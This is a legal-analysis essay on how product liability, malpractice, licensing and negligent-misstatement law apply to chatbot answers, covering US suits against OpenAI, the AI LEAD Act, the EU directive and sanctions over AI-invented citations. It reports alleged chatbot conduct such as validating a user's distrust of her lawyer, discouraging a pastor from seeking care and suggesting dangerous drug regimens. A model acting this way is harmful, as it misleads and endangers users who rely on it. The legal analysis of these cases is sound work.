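The next important ruling may come from California, where courts have consolidated a group of suits over ChatGPT. OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the judges accept that description, the product liability claims will probably fail. The National Law Review calls the classification unsettled and predicts that it will reach appeal courts before 2030. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China has already refused to treat generative AI as a product (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026, *China Law and Practice*).

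Americans are filing suits faster than courts are resolving the questions they raise. Stan counted more than 20 against OpenAI by June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states announced suits on October 14. Some of the disputes in these cases concern issues other than classification. OpenAI tried and failed to have a federal suit over a murder-suicide dismissed or paused on the basis of a related state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

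### A bad design and a false sentence

Many of the best-known suits allege that chatbots flattered, manipulated or encouraged vulnerable users, but at least two from 2026 concern wrong answers. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier in the year sued over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up for reducing her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

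Under Judge Conway's distinction, the parents would have a weak product claim if they alleged only that the schedule was wrong, because the schedule is expression within the app. They would have a stronger claim if they alleged that ChatGPT should not write such schedules for anyone, because stopping some anti-seizure drugs too quickly can be fatal. That criticism would apply even to a user whose schedule was sound.

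Under the third Restatement's test, the parents would then need to propose a safer design, such as a system that sends the user to a doctor. If a competing chatbot already did this, they could cite it to show that the design was feasible. They would also have to prove that the safer design would probably have saved their daughter. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot that refuses such questions would harm people who cannot reach a doctor, and a court would have to take that harm into account.

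An isolated factual error is much harder to present as a design defect. Suppose a chatbot gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller correctly 9,999 times and wrongly once. A user injured by the wrong answer might argue that the chatbot should have been designed to copy the dose from the official label. If no such safeguard would have prevented the error, the user would have to argue that an error rate of one in 10,000 is too high.

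A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, questions whether *Garcia* was really about design and quotes the chatbot's last messages to the boy. The objection has some force, because the harm in all these cases came through words. But a judge can decide whether a company should have added an age check or a referral to a doctor without deciding whether any particular sentence was true. The judge can't separate those questions when the only thing wrong with the system is that it gave a false answer.

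### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the classification of AI systems by statute. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would treat every AI system as a product. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue in federal court. A claimant could succeed against a developer by proving that harm resulted from:

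- a failure to take reasonable care in the design
- a failure to take reasonable care over instructions and warnings
- a breach of an express warranty
- a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous

Only the claims for breach of warranty and for a dangerous defect would impose strict liability. The bill defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that hallucinations were not part of its design. A claimant who alleges careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill leaves some doubt about whether this requirement also applies to strict liability claims, because the provision refers to the clause on careless design but repeats the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the clause on strict liability.

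The bill departs most sharply from existing product law by defining harm to include financial and reputational injury. A subscriber who paid a tax penalty because of a false answer could sue for carelessness in the system's design. The bill also voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for such harm, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps of 12 months' fees might be unenforceable.

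Deployers would mostly avoid liability. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it intentionally misused the system and so caused the harm. Otherwise the court would dismiss the deployer from the case on request, if the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place.

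The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page lists it only as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Other proposals have followed. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

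### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) makes software a product, whether a customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. AI developers count as manufacturers. The directive covers free products supplied commercially, but not open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

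A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person need not prove fault, but a court must still decide what people can reasonably expect of a chatbot. A warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. An older model is not defective merely because a better one exists. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, the court must consider its failure to do so. This rule would help a patient whose drug-interaction checker missed a dangerous combination.

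The directive also covers component makers. If a medical company builds a developer's model into its own dosing app and the model makes the app defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. The medical company would count as a manufacturer even if it had only put its name on an app that another firm built. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the medical company's instructions. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, though the one that pays may recover money from the other under national law.

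Proof is the main obstacle for a patient who knows only that the app gave a bad dose. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results and records of the conversation. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
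- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the directive's articles, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and the patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

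A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer will struggle to use this defence for hallucinations in general, since it warns users about them in its notices. It might still argue that nobody could have found the particular weakness that caused the injury. However, the recitals state that a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

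The directive came into force on December 8, 2024, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products. An existing chatbot can come under the new rules if the developer modifies it substantially. An update counts as a substantial modification only if it meets the test in product safety law. Where that law has no test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also alter or increase the danger.

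Counsel should check the national statute before relying on the directive. If a member state misses the deadline for transposing the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

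### *KRONE* and the exclusion of information

The directive's recitals state that information is not a product, so product liability does not apply to the content of digital files such as media files and e-books. This may also exclude many chatbot answers.

That exclusion matches *VI v KRONE* (2021), case C-65/20, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unconnected with the newspaper as a physical object, and the directive did not cover services. The reader could still sue under other national rules, such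 as those on fault.

If a chatbot gave the same advice today, its developer would argue that the answer was information and that *KRONE* should apply. The injured user would reply that generating advice is the software's function, so software that recommends hours instead of minutes is itself defective, whereas a newspaper is the same physical object whatever advice it prints.

The user's argument is stronger, though courts have not settled the point. The recital excludes the content of files, and its examples are works written and stored in advance. It also states that software can cause damage "through its execution". Another recital treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system, so information can make a product defective when the product depends on it. The strongest claims will concern systems with a defined task, such as calculating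 a dose. A general chatbot that repeats a mistaken remedy from a website is closer to the newspaper.

Wachter and colleagues consider a German ruling against Google over its autocomplete suggestions a more promising basis for a duty of truth than product liability. They are mainly concerned with subtle inaccuracies that slowly degrade public knowledge. Product liability can do little about those because it compensates particular people for particular injuries.

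### Which wrong answers the law reaches

The outcome depends on both the system's task and the user's loss, as these four examples show.

| Wrong answer | Loss | United States | European Union, under the new directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing app recommends ten times the right amount | Bodily injury | Strong claim if the app counts as a product and a safer design was available | Strong claim |
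| A general chatbot wrongly calls a symptom harmless | Bodily injury | Possible claim over the design, weak claim over the sentence alone | Possible claim, if the answer is not mere "information" |
| A tax chatbot gives the wrong filing deadline | A penalty | Usually no claim | No claim |
| A chatbot falsely calls a named person a thief | Reputation | Usually no claim | No claim |

American courts exclude pure economic loss from most product claims. In *East River v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let the charterers of four supertankers sue in tort over faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that a business can bargain for a warranty against a product that fails to work, but few people can prepare for an injury. The Court also feared that manufacturers would owe unlimited sums, because one faulty product can cause financial losses to a long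 chain of people who never dealt with its maker.

That fear is realistic for AI. One wrong answer about a tax deadline could reach thousands of users, each of whom might pass the loss on to employees or creditors. Courts were protecting publishers from similar claims well before then. In two of the decisions that the Ninth Circuit cited, investors who lost money by relying on errors in publications from Standard & Poor's and Dow Jones recovered nothing. The Court's argument about bargaining is much weaker for a chatbot subscriber, who has to accept a standard contract that promises no accuracy.

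The European directive reaches the same result by listing the losses it covers: death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. Companies cannot claim for their own losses, since the directive compensates only natural persons. A person can recover wages lost because of an injury, but not a tax penalty, even if the same defective system caused both. The directive's recitals leave claims for other losses to other areas of law.

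## Professional malpractice and AI advice

An accountant who carelessly gives a client the wrong filing deadline must usually pay for the resulting penalty under malpractice law, a form of negligence law that governs doctors, lawyers, accountants and other professionals. If a tax chatbot gave the wrong date, the client would recover nothing under product liability because the loss is only financial. People who lose money or damage their health by following AI advice therefore have good reason to argue that malpractice law should cover AI systems too.

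### What a client has to prove

In a malpractice claim, the client must prove that a professional relationship existed, that the professional fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession, and that this failure caused a loss. *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980) shows how these elements work. Joan Togstad asked a Minneapolis lawyer whether she could sue over medical treatment that had left her husband paralysed. The lawyer told her he did not think she had a case. He charged her nothing, consulted no medical expert and did not mention the two-year deadline for suing, which then passed. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict of about $650,000 for the couple.

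The lawyer argued that Togstad had never become his client. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) quotes the court's test, which says an attorney-client relationship forms when a person seeks and receives legal advice from an attorney in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. The relationship requires neither a fee nor a written contract. The couple also had to prove that they would have won the medical case if they had brought it in time.

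A professional owes the client skill and care but does not have to guarantee a correct answer. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), a California divorce lawyer assumed that a husband's military pension belonged to him alone. The California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award to the wife because the lawyer had not researched the question. It explained that a lawyer who researches an unsettled point and makes an informed judgment is not liable if the judgment turns out to be wrong. By the same principle, a radiologist who reads an ambiguous scan as harmless is not negligent if competent colleagues would have read it the same way.

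Those colleagues largely define the standard. In ordinary negligence cases, a court can find that a whole industry is careless. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although few other tugs carried them. Courts defer much more to the professions. They generally ask what competent practitioners do, and unless the mistake is obvious, the client needs an expert witness from the profession to explain that to the jury. A few courts have departed from this approach. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely give it to patients that young.

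### Lawyers who file invented citations

A professional who uses AI owes the same duty as one who does not. The clearest evidence is that courts have punished lawyers for citing cases or quotations that an AI system made up.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) describes one such case in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and the credit-reporting company Experian, claiming that a thief had opened a car loan in his name. The trial judge penalised Fletcher's lawyer for suing without even a minimal investigation. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed a reply brief in the appeal against that penalty. The appeal judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. One misstatement was that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty, when it had upheld one.

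Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free databases she named and could not find the quotations in any of them. Her other two sources were AI products. When the judges asked directly, she admitted using AI, but only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her, concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief, and ordered her to pay $2,500. They said they would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid.

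The Fifth Circuit did this without a special rule. It had earlier proposed one requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the text it generated. It dropped the proposal after lawyers, judges and professors pointed out that existing rules already required accurate filings.

Lawyers cannot pass the duty on to their staff or suppliers either. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers blamed false citations on typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI had produced them. According to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, they eventually conceded that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission and that nobody had checked the citations. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months.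 In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product made for lawyers. AEI reports that the Sixth Circuit held that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

### How common the problem is

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely cited count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts it at 2,334 cases worldwide. His count, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it leaves out false citations that no judge noticed. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

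The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 1,492 American entries. In 885 of them the party had no lawyer, and 587 involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. When courts ordered someone to pay money, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was more than $110,000.

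In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. But Charlotin later counted fewer cases each quarter, with 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. However, American entries involving lawyers had already reached 361 by mid-October, compared with 207 in all of 2025. Elrod also noted that AI now often attributes false quotations to real cases, an error that is harder to spot than an invented case. Some of the decline may therefore reflect errors that courts have missed.

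### What clients can recover and what professions require

A fine for a false citation protects the court, but a client whose case suffers must bring a separate malpractice claim. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026), a New York federal judge entered judgment against a company because its lawyer kept filing invented citations despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), the company's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit. The company could easily prove carelessness, but to recover the value of the lost case it would also have to show that a competent lawyer would have obtained a better result.

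Proving that a lawyer's error lost a case can be difficult when the case was weak. In June 2026 a patient who had sued a Michigan hospital for malpractice failed to win a new trial, and the state's appeals court sanctioned the patient's lawyer for citing invented precedents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). To recover from the lawyer for the lost appeal, the patient would have to show that real precedents would have won it.

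Professional bodies have applied practitioners' existing duties to the use of AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) tells lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of the AI they use, protect clients' confidences and review its output. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. An expert witness in a malpractice case can cite these statements as evidence of what competent practitioners do, though they do not themselves decide the case.

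A doctor can be negligent by trusting an AI system or by ignoring it. Suppose a system recommends ten times the usual dose of a heart drug. A doctor who prescribes that dose without question is negligent if a competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. If the system correctly warns that two drugs are dangerous together, a doctor who dismisses the warning without a reason may also be negligent. At present, a doctor who does not use such a system is probably not negligent in most fields. That will change if most competent doctors come to rely on one, because the standard of care follows the profession's practice.

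### *Nippon Life* and legal advice from ChatGPT

Many people ask a chatbot for advice because they have no professional to ask. If they cite a case in court that the chatbot invented, the judge can hold them responsible. Pierga mentions a self-represented Missouri litigant who had to pay $10,000 after citing invented cases. A client penalized because a lawyer cited invented cases could sue the lawyer, which raises the question of whether a chatbot's user could similarly sue its supplier.

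*Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI* nearly raises that question. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it again. About a year later, when her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case, she uploaded his message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT responded that he was, and that she then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion in February 2025.

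She then brought a second lawsuit. Curtis-Ives (2026) reports in *ChatGPT on trial* that Nippon counted 44 motions, demands and other filings in that lawsuit alone, plus 14 requests that the court accept certain facts without proof. Nippon says that ChatGPT helped with all of them and that one cited a nonexistent case, *Carr v. Gateway*. On March 4, 2026, Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from giving legal assistance in Illinois.

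Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. It does not claim malpractice, and probably could not have even if a human lawyer had written the filings, because lawyers generally owe a duty of care to their clients, not to their clients' opponents. Any malpractice claim would more naturally belong to Dela Torre, who gave up sound legal advice for a case she could not win.

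In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports its argument that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It also points out that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's ability to pass the bar exam and changed its terms in October 2025 to forbid users from seeking tailored legal advice. Nippon treats the change as proof that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for such advice.

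Kalish (2026) analysed the case in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* on October 9, 2026, while it was still pending. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a program that predicts words. But both descriptions can be true, because a program that predicts words can still draft a useful motion. Kalish's observation about the statute may matter more. Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a 1917 law that specifically stops corporations from providing legal services. If Nippon loses because the older law covers only a "person", the ruling would leave open whether the 1917 law applies to chatbots and whether OpenAI owed Dela Torre a duty of care.

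### The Florida pastor's suit over medical advice

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, is in a stronger position than Nippon because he received the advice himself. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the complaint describes months of conversations about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT allegedly told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes. Winters says he had serious symptoms of the embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else.

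The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from the pastor's lawyers, says the suit accuses OpenAI of negligence, of violating California's consumer-protection and privacy laws, and of practising medicine without authorisation. The lawyers mention malpractice only as a comparison, arguing that a physician who gave the same advice would be guilty of it. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

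If the court accepted the comparison, Winters would have a fairly conventional case. A doctor could testify about how a competent physician would respond to a patient who reported the same symptoms in writing, and whether earlier treatment would have prevented Winters's emergency. His difficulty is establishing a professional relationship. He relied on ChatGPT for months, but the *Togstad* test depends on whether a reasonable person would have done so, and it concerns advice from an attorney. OpenAI will argue that no reasonable person takes a general chatbot for a doctor, especially when the chatbot's terms warn against relying on it.

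The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. But Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) had reported a similar suit in May. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student, alleges that ChatGPT recommended the drug combination he overdosed on. They too accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, but their claims for damages rest on defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

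### Why a licence is a different matter

Claims over legal advice and medical advice both rely partly on licensing rules. Licensing law governs who may give professional advice, while malpractice law governs whether the advice was competent. A licensed surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient has committed malpractice but has not broken licensing law. Someone without a license may commit a crime by diagnosing appendicitis, even if the diagnosis is correct and the patient loses nothing.

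In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court considered how unlicensed practice relates to malpractice. A chiropractor without a medical licence had treated a woman who then became paralysed. The court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because a licence would not have made the treatment any safer. The patient had to prove that the treatment itself lacked proper skill and care. But the court also held that someone who practises medicine without a licence must meet the standard of a qualified doctor. By that reasoning, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT has no legal skill might answer a charge of unlicensed practice, but it would be a poor defence to a malpractice claim against a company that had offered its chatbot as a lawyer.

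New York's legislature later changed the first part of that ruling. Under section 4504 of the state's civil practice rules, practising medicine without authorisation is now initial proof of negligence if it causes an injury. A legislature could adopt a similar rule for AI systems, and the company would then have to show that its advice was competent.

Recent chatbot laws mostly regulate how chatbots present themselves or what they are permitted to do. California's AB 489, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy an AI system from suggesting, through its wording or design, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce it. Compliance doesn't depend on whether the advice is accurate, so a company can break the law by having its chatbot call itself "Dr. Lee" even if the chatbot's diagnosis is correct. The Nelson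 family's suit includes a claim under a California provision that appears to be AB 489. The timing may be an obstacle, because some of the conversations date from 2024, before AB 489 took effect.

Illinois goes further for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) prohibits companies from offering AI therapy and therapists from leaving treatment decisions to AI, though therapists can use it for tasks such as scheduling. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The ban applies regardless of the quality of the AI's advice, so it blocks helpful therapy as well as harmful therapy.

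New York's Senate Bill 7263 comes closer to malpractice because it would let users recover damages. It covers substantive chatbot advice, in fields including medicine and law, that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would be no defence. The bill places liability on the company that owns, operates or deploys the chatbot and exempts outside developers that license their technology to that company. If a hospital ran a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the hospital would be liable but OpenAI would not, unless OpenAI ran the service itself. The bill would be stricter than malpractice law because the user would have to prove a loss but not carelessness. Broad bans on advice are open to challenge under the constitutional protection of speech.

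Treating a defendant as a professional can reduce what a claimant recovers. California caps the amount a patient can recover from a doctor for pain and suffering. For cases filed in 2026, the cap is $470,000 if the patient survived. It protects licensed healthcare providers, so a software company sued for ordinary negligence cannot use it. Legislators who extend malpractice law to AI suppliers should decide whether to give those suppliers its protections as well as its duties.

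### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026, Utah's AI office announced a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI in a doctor's role, to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that covers the system's decisions. The trial includes about 190 common drugs and excludes others, such as strong painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can issue renewals in that class on its own.

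The insurance gives an injured patient someone to collect from and the insurer a reason to watch the error rate. It does not settle what the patient must prove, but renewals are a good place to start because the task is narrow. If the system renews a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose records show failing kidneys, a doctor can look at the same records and say whether a competent colleague would have renewed the drug. A court could apply the existing medical standard with little change. This would be harder for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject without seeing the user's medical records.

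### What to compare an AI adviser with

If a court or legislature decides that an AI supplier owes a professional duty, it must also define competent advice. It could judge the system against a competent human professional, similar AI systems, or the purpose for which the supplier sold it.

Holding AI advice to the standard of a human professional gives people the same protection whether they consult a person or a machine. It also stops a company from replacing a tax adviser with a cheaper, worse system and then asking to be held to a lower standard. Courts already have expert witnesses who can apply the professional standard.

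Critics of the human standard object that AI systems make different mistakes from people. Suppose doctors miss a certain cancer in 10 of every 100 patients who have it, and a system misses it in four, but one of those four cases is so obvious that any doctor would have seen it. That patient would win under the human standard, even though the system is better overall. This does not seem unfair to the supplier, because the law treats doctors the same way. An excellent surgeon who operates on the wrong knee is liable to that patient, even if she has performed thousands of successful operations.

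The more serious weakness is that the human standard can be too low. A well-designed system can check a prescription against every published drug interaction in a few seconds, which no doctor can do. If a system misses a rare interaction that most doctors would also have missed, the human standard would excuse the mistake, even though the supplier could have prevented it at little expense.

Comparing the system with similar ones would deal with that problem. An expert could put the same question to several competing systems, in the versions available at the time, and count how many gave the dangerous answer. Nobody can test human doctors so neatly. But suppliers might all be careless in the same way, particularly if they use the same few models. In the Stanford study of legal research tools, every product hallucinated, so a lawyer harmed by a typical one would have lost under a standard that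 only compared it with its rivals. Courts defer to medical custom partly because doctors have training requirements, licensing boards and duties to patients. The AI industry has no comparable system, so a court should treat its custom as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* treated that of tugboat owners. The custom is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it can still fall short of it.

The third comparison depends on what the supplier invited people to use the system for. Malpractice law already partly does this, since a doctor who claims to be a heart specialist must meet a specialist's standard. A product sold as an "AI tax adviser" would have to match a competent tax adviser, while a general chatbot would not have to match every profession it can discuss. Companies might then promise expertise in their advertisements and deny it in their terms of use. A court can prevent this by judging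 the product as customers encounter it, including its name, advertisements and the answers it is designed to give.

This third approach is the best way to decide whether a professional standard applies at all. Once it applies, the human professional should set the minimum, and a similar system's better performance should count as evidence that the supplier could have done more. Like a doctor, the supplier would not guarantee every answer, and it could defend one that turned out to be wrong if a competent professional with the same information might have given it.

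### When a supplier invites professional reliance

A specialised deployer can invite professional reliance by using a professional title, asking for the facts of the customer's case, recommending a particular course of action, or offering the service in place of an appointment. A clinic does the last three if its app asks a patient about her chest pain and tells her that she does not need to come in. She reasonably expects the clinic's medical judgment, and the clinic should owe her the same care as if a nurse had answered the telephone.

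A general developer usually does much less. If a user asks a general chatbot what causes chest pain and it lists the common causes, it supplies information much as an encyclopedia would. The user would need another ground for a claim, such as negligent misstatement, which can cover careless information outside the professions. The answer becomes more like professional advice when the chatbot takes the user's age, symptoms and test results and tells him to stay at home, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Winters. Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer whom Pierga quotes, would draw the line according to what a company builds its system to do and to refuse. In his view, OpenAI crossed that line by building ChatGPT without such refusals.

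Kahana's test is helpful because a company controls what its system refuses. But a missing refusal alone is weak evidence that the company invited people to rely on the system as a professional, since most reference books don't restrict what readers can look up either. The evidence is stronger if the company also advertises the system for personal medical decisions, or has seen that many users treat it as their doctor and designs it to encourage this. Boasting that the system passed the bar exam is evidence of intermediate strength, because the company is claiming that the system knows some law but is not offering to have it represent users.

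The deployer may also create the relationship without the developer's involvement. Suppose an accounting firm puts a general model behind a button marked "Ask our tax advisers", and the model gives a client the wrong deadline. The client relied on the firm's name and may not know which company trained the model. The firm should owe the client the same duty as if one of its accountants had replied, while the developer has not offered that client any professional service.

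## Negligent misstatement and defamation cases over chatbot answers

A person who loses money by following a chatbot's wrong answer may have a claim for negligent misstatement, even if nobody offered professional advice. This claim, which North American lawyers usually call negligent misrepresentation, covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relied. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime would instead sue for defamation, because they have not relied on the answer. Courts have now ruled on chatbot answers in both kinds of case, though mostly over small sums or at an early stage.

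### Who can sue over a careless statement

For decades after *Derry v Peek*, English lawyers assumed that an honest but careless speaker was liable only to someone with whom he had a contract or a relationship of trust. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords held that someone who gives information can also owe a duty of care to a person he knows will trust his skill or judgment, even without a contract or a fee. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, was about to book advertising on its own credit for a client, Easipower. Through its bank, it asked Easipower's bankers, Heller & Partners, whether the client was financially sound. Heller gave a favourable answer free of charge, Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The agency still lost its case, because Heller had supplied the information "without responsibility".

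The usual American rule is section 552 of the second Restatement of Torts. It applies to people who, in the course of business, supply false information to guide others in their business transactions. If they failed to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating the information, they must compensate anyone who justifiably relied on it for the resulting financial loss. The phrase "business transactions" leaves some doubt about whether the rule protects consumers, such as a traveller who asks about a refund. State law also varies. Illinois courts usually allow such a claim for pure economic loss only against a business that supplies information for others' guidance. A company selling an AI research tool fits that description better than a retailer whose chatbot helps sell its goods.

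Section 552 also restricts who can sue. The claimant must belong to the limited group that the supplier meant to guide, or that it knew the recipient would pass the information to, and must have lost money in the kind of transaction that the supplier had in mind. The classic reason for such a limit comes from *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in New York's highest court. An accounting firm had certified a balance sheet showing that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not which lenders. Ultramares relied on a copy, lent money and lost it. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected its negligence claim because one careless mistake would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed the fraud claim to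 go to a new trial, since a jury might find that the accountants had no genuine belief in the figures.

Cardozo had been more generous to the plaintiff in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), where a bean seller hired public weighers who overstated the weight. The buyer recovered his overpayment from the weighers because they knew he would pay according to their certificate and had sent him a copy.

A deployer whose chatbot answers customers' questions about its own products is much like the weighers in *Glanzer v. Shepard*. It knows who will use the answer and for what purchase, and the likely loss is close to the purchase price. The developer of a general chatbot has a better argument against liability under *Ultramares*. Although each answer goes to one user, the same mistake may reach thousands, and the developer cannot know whether they will use it to settle a bet or to buy a company. A court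 that followed *Winter v. Putnam*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, might find that the developer owed those users no duty to check facts.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known award against a deployer is the C$650.88 that Jake Moffatt won from Air Canada. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within days. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the claim.

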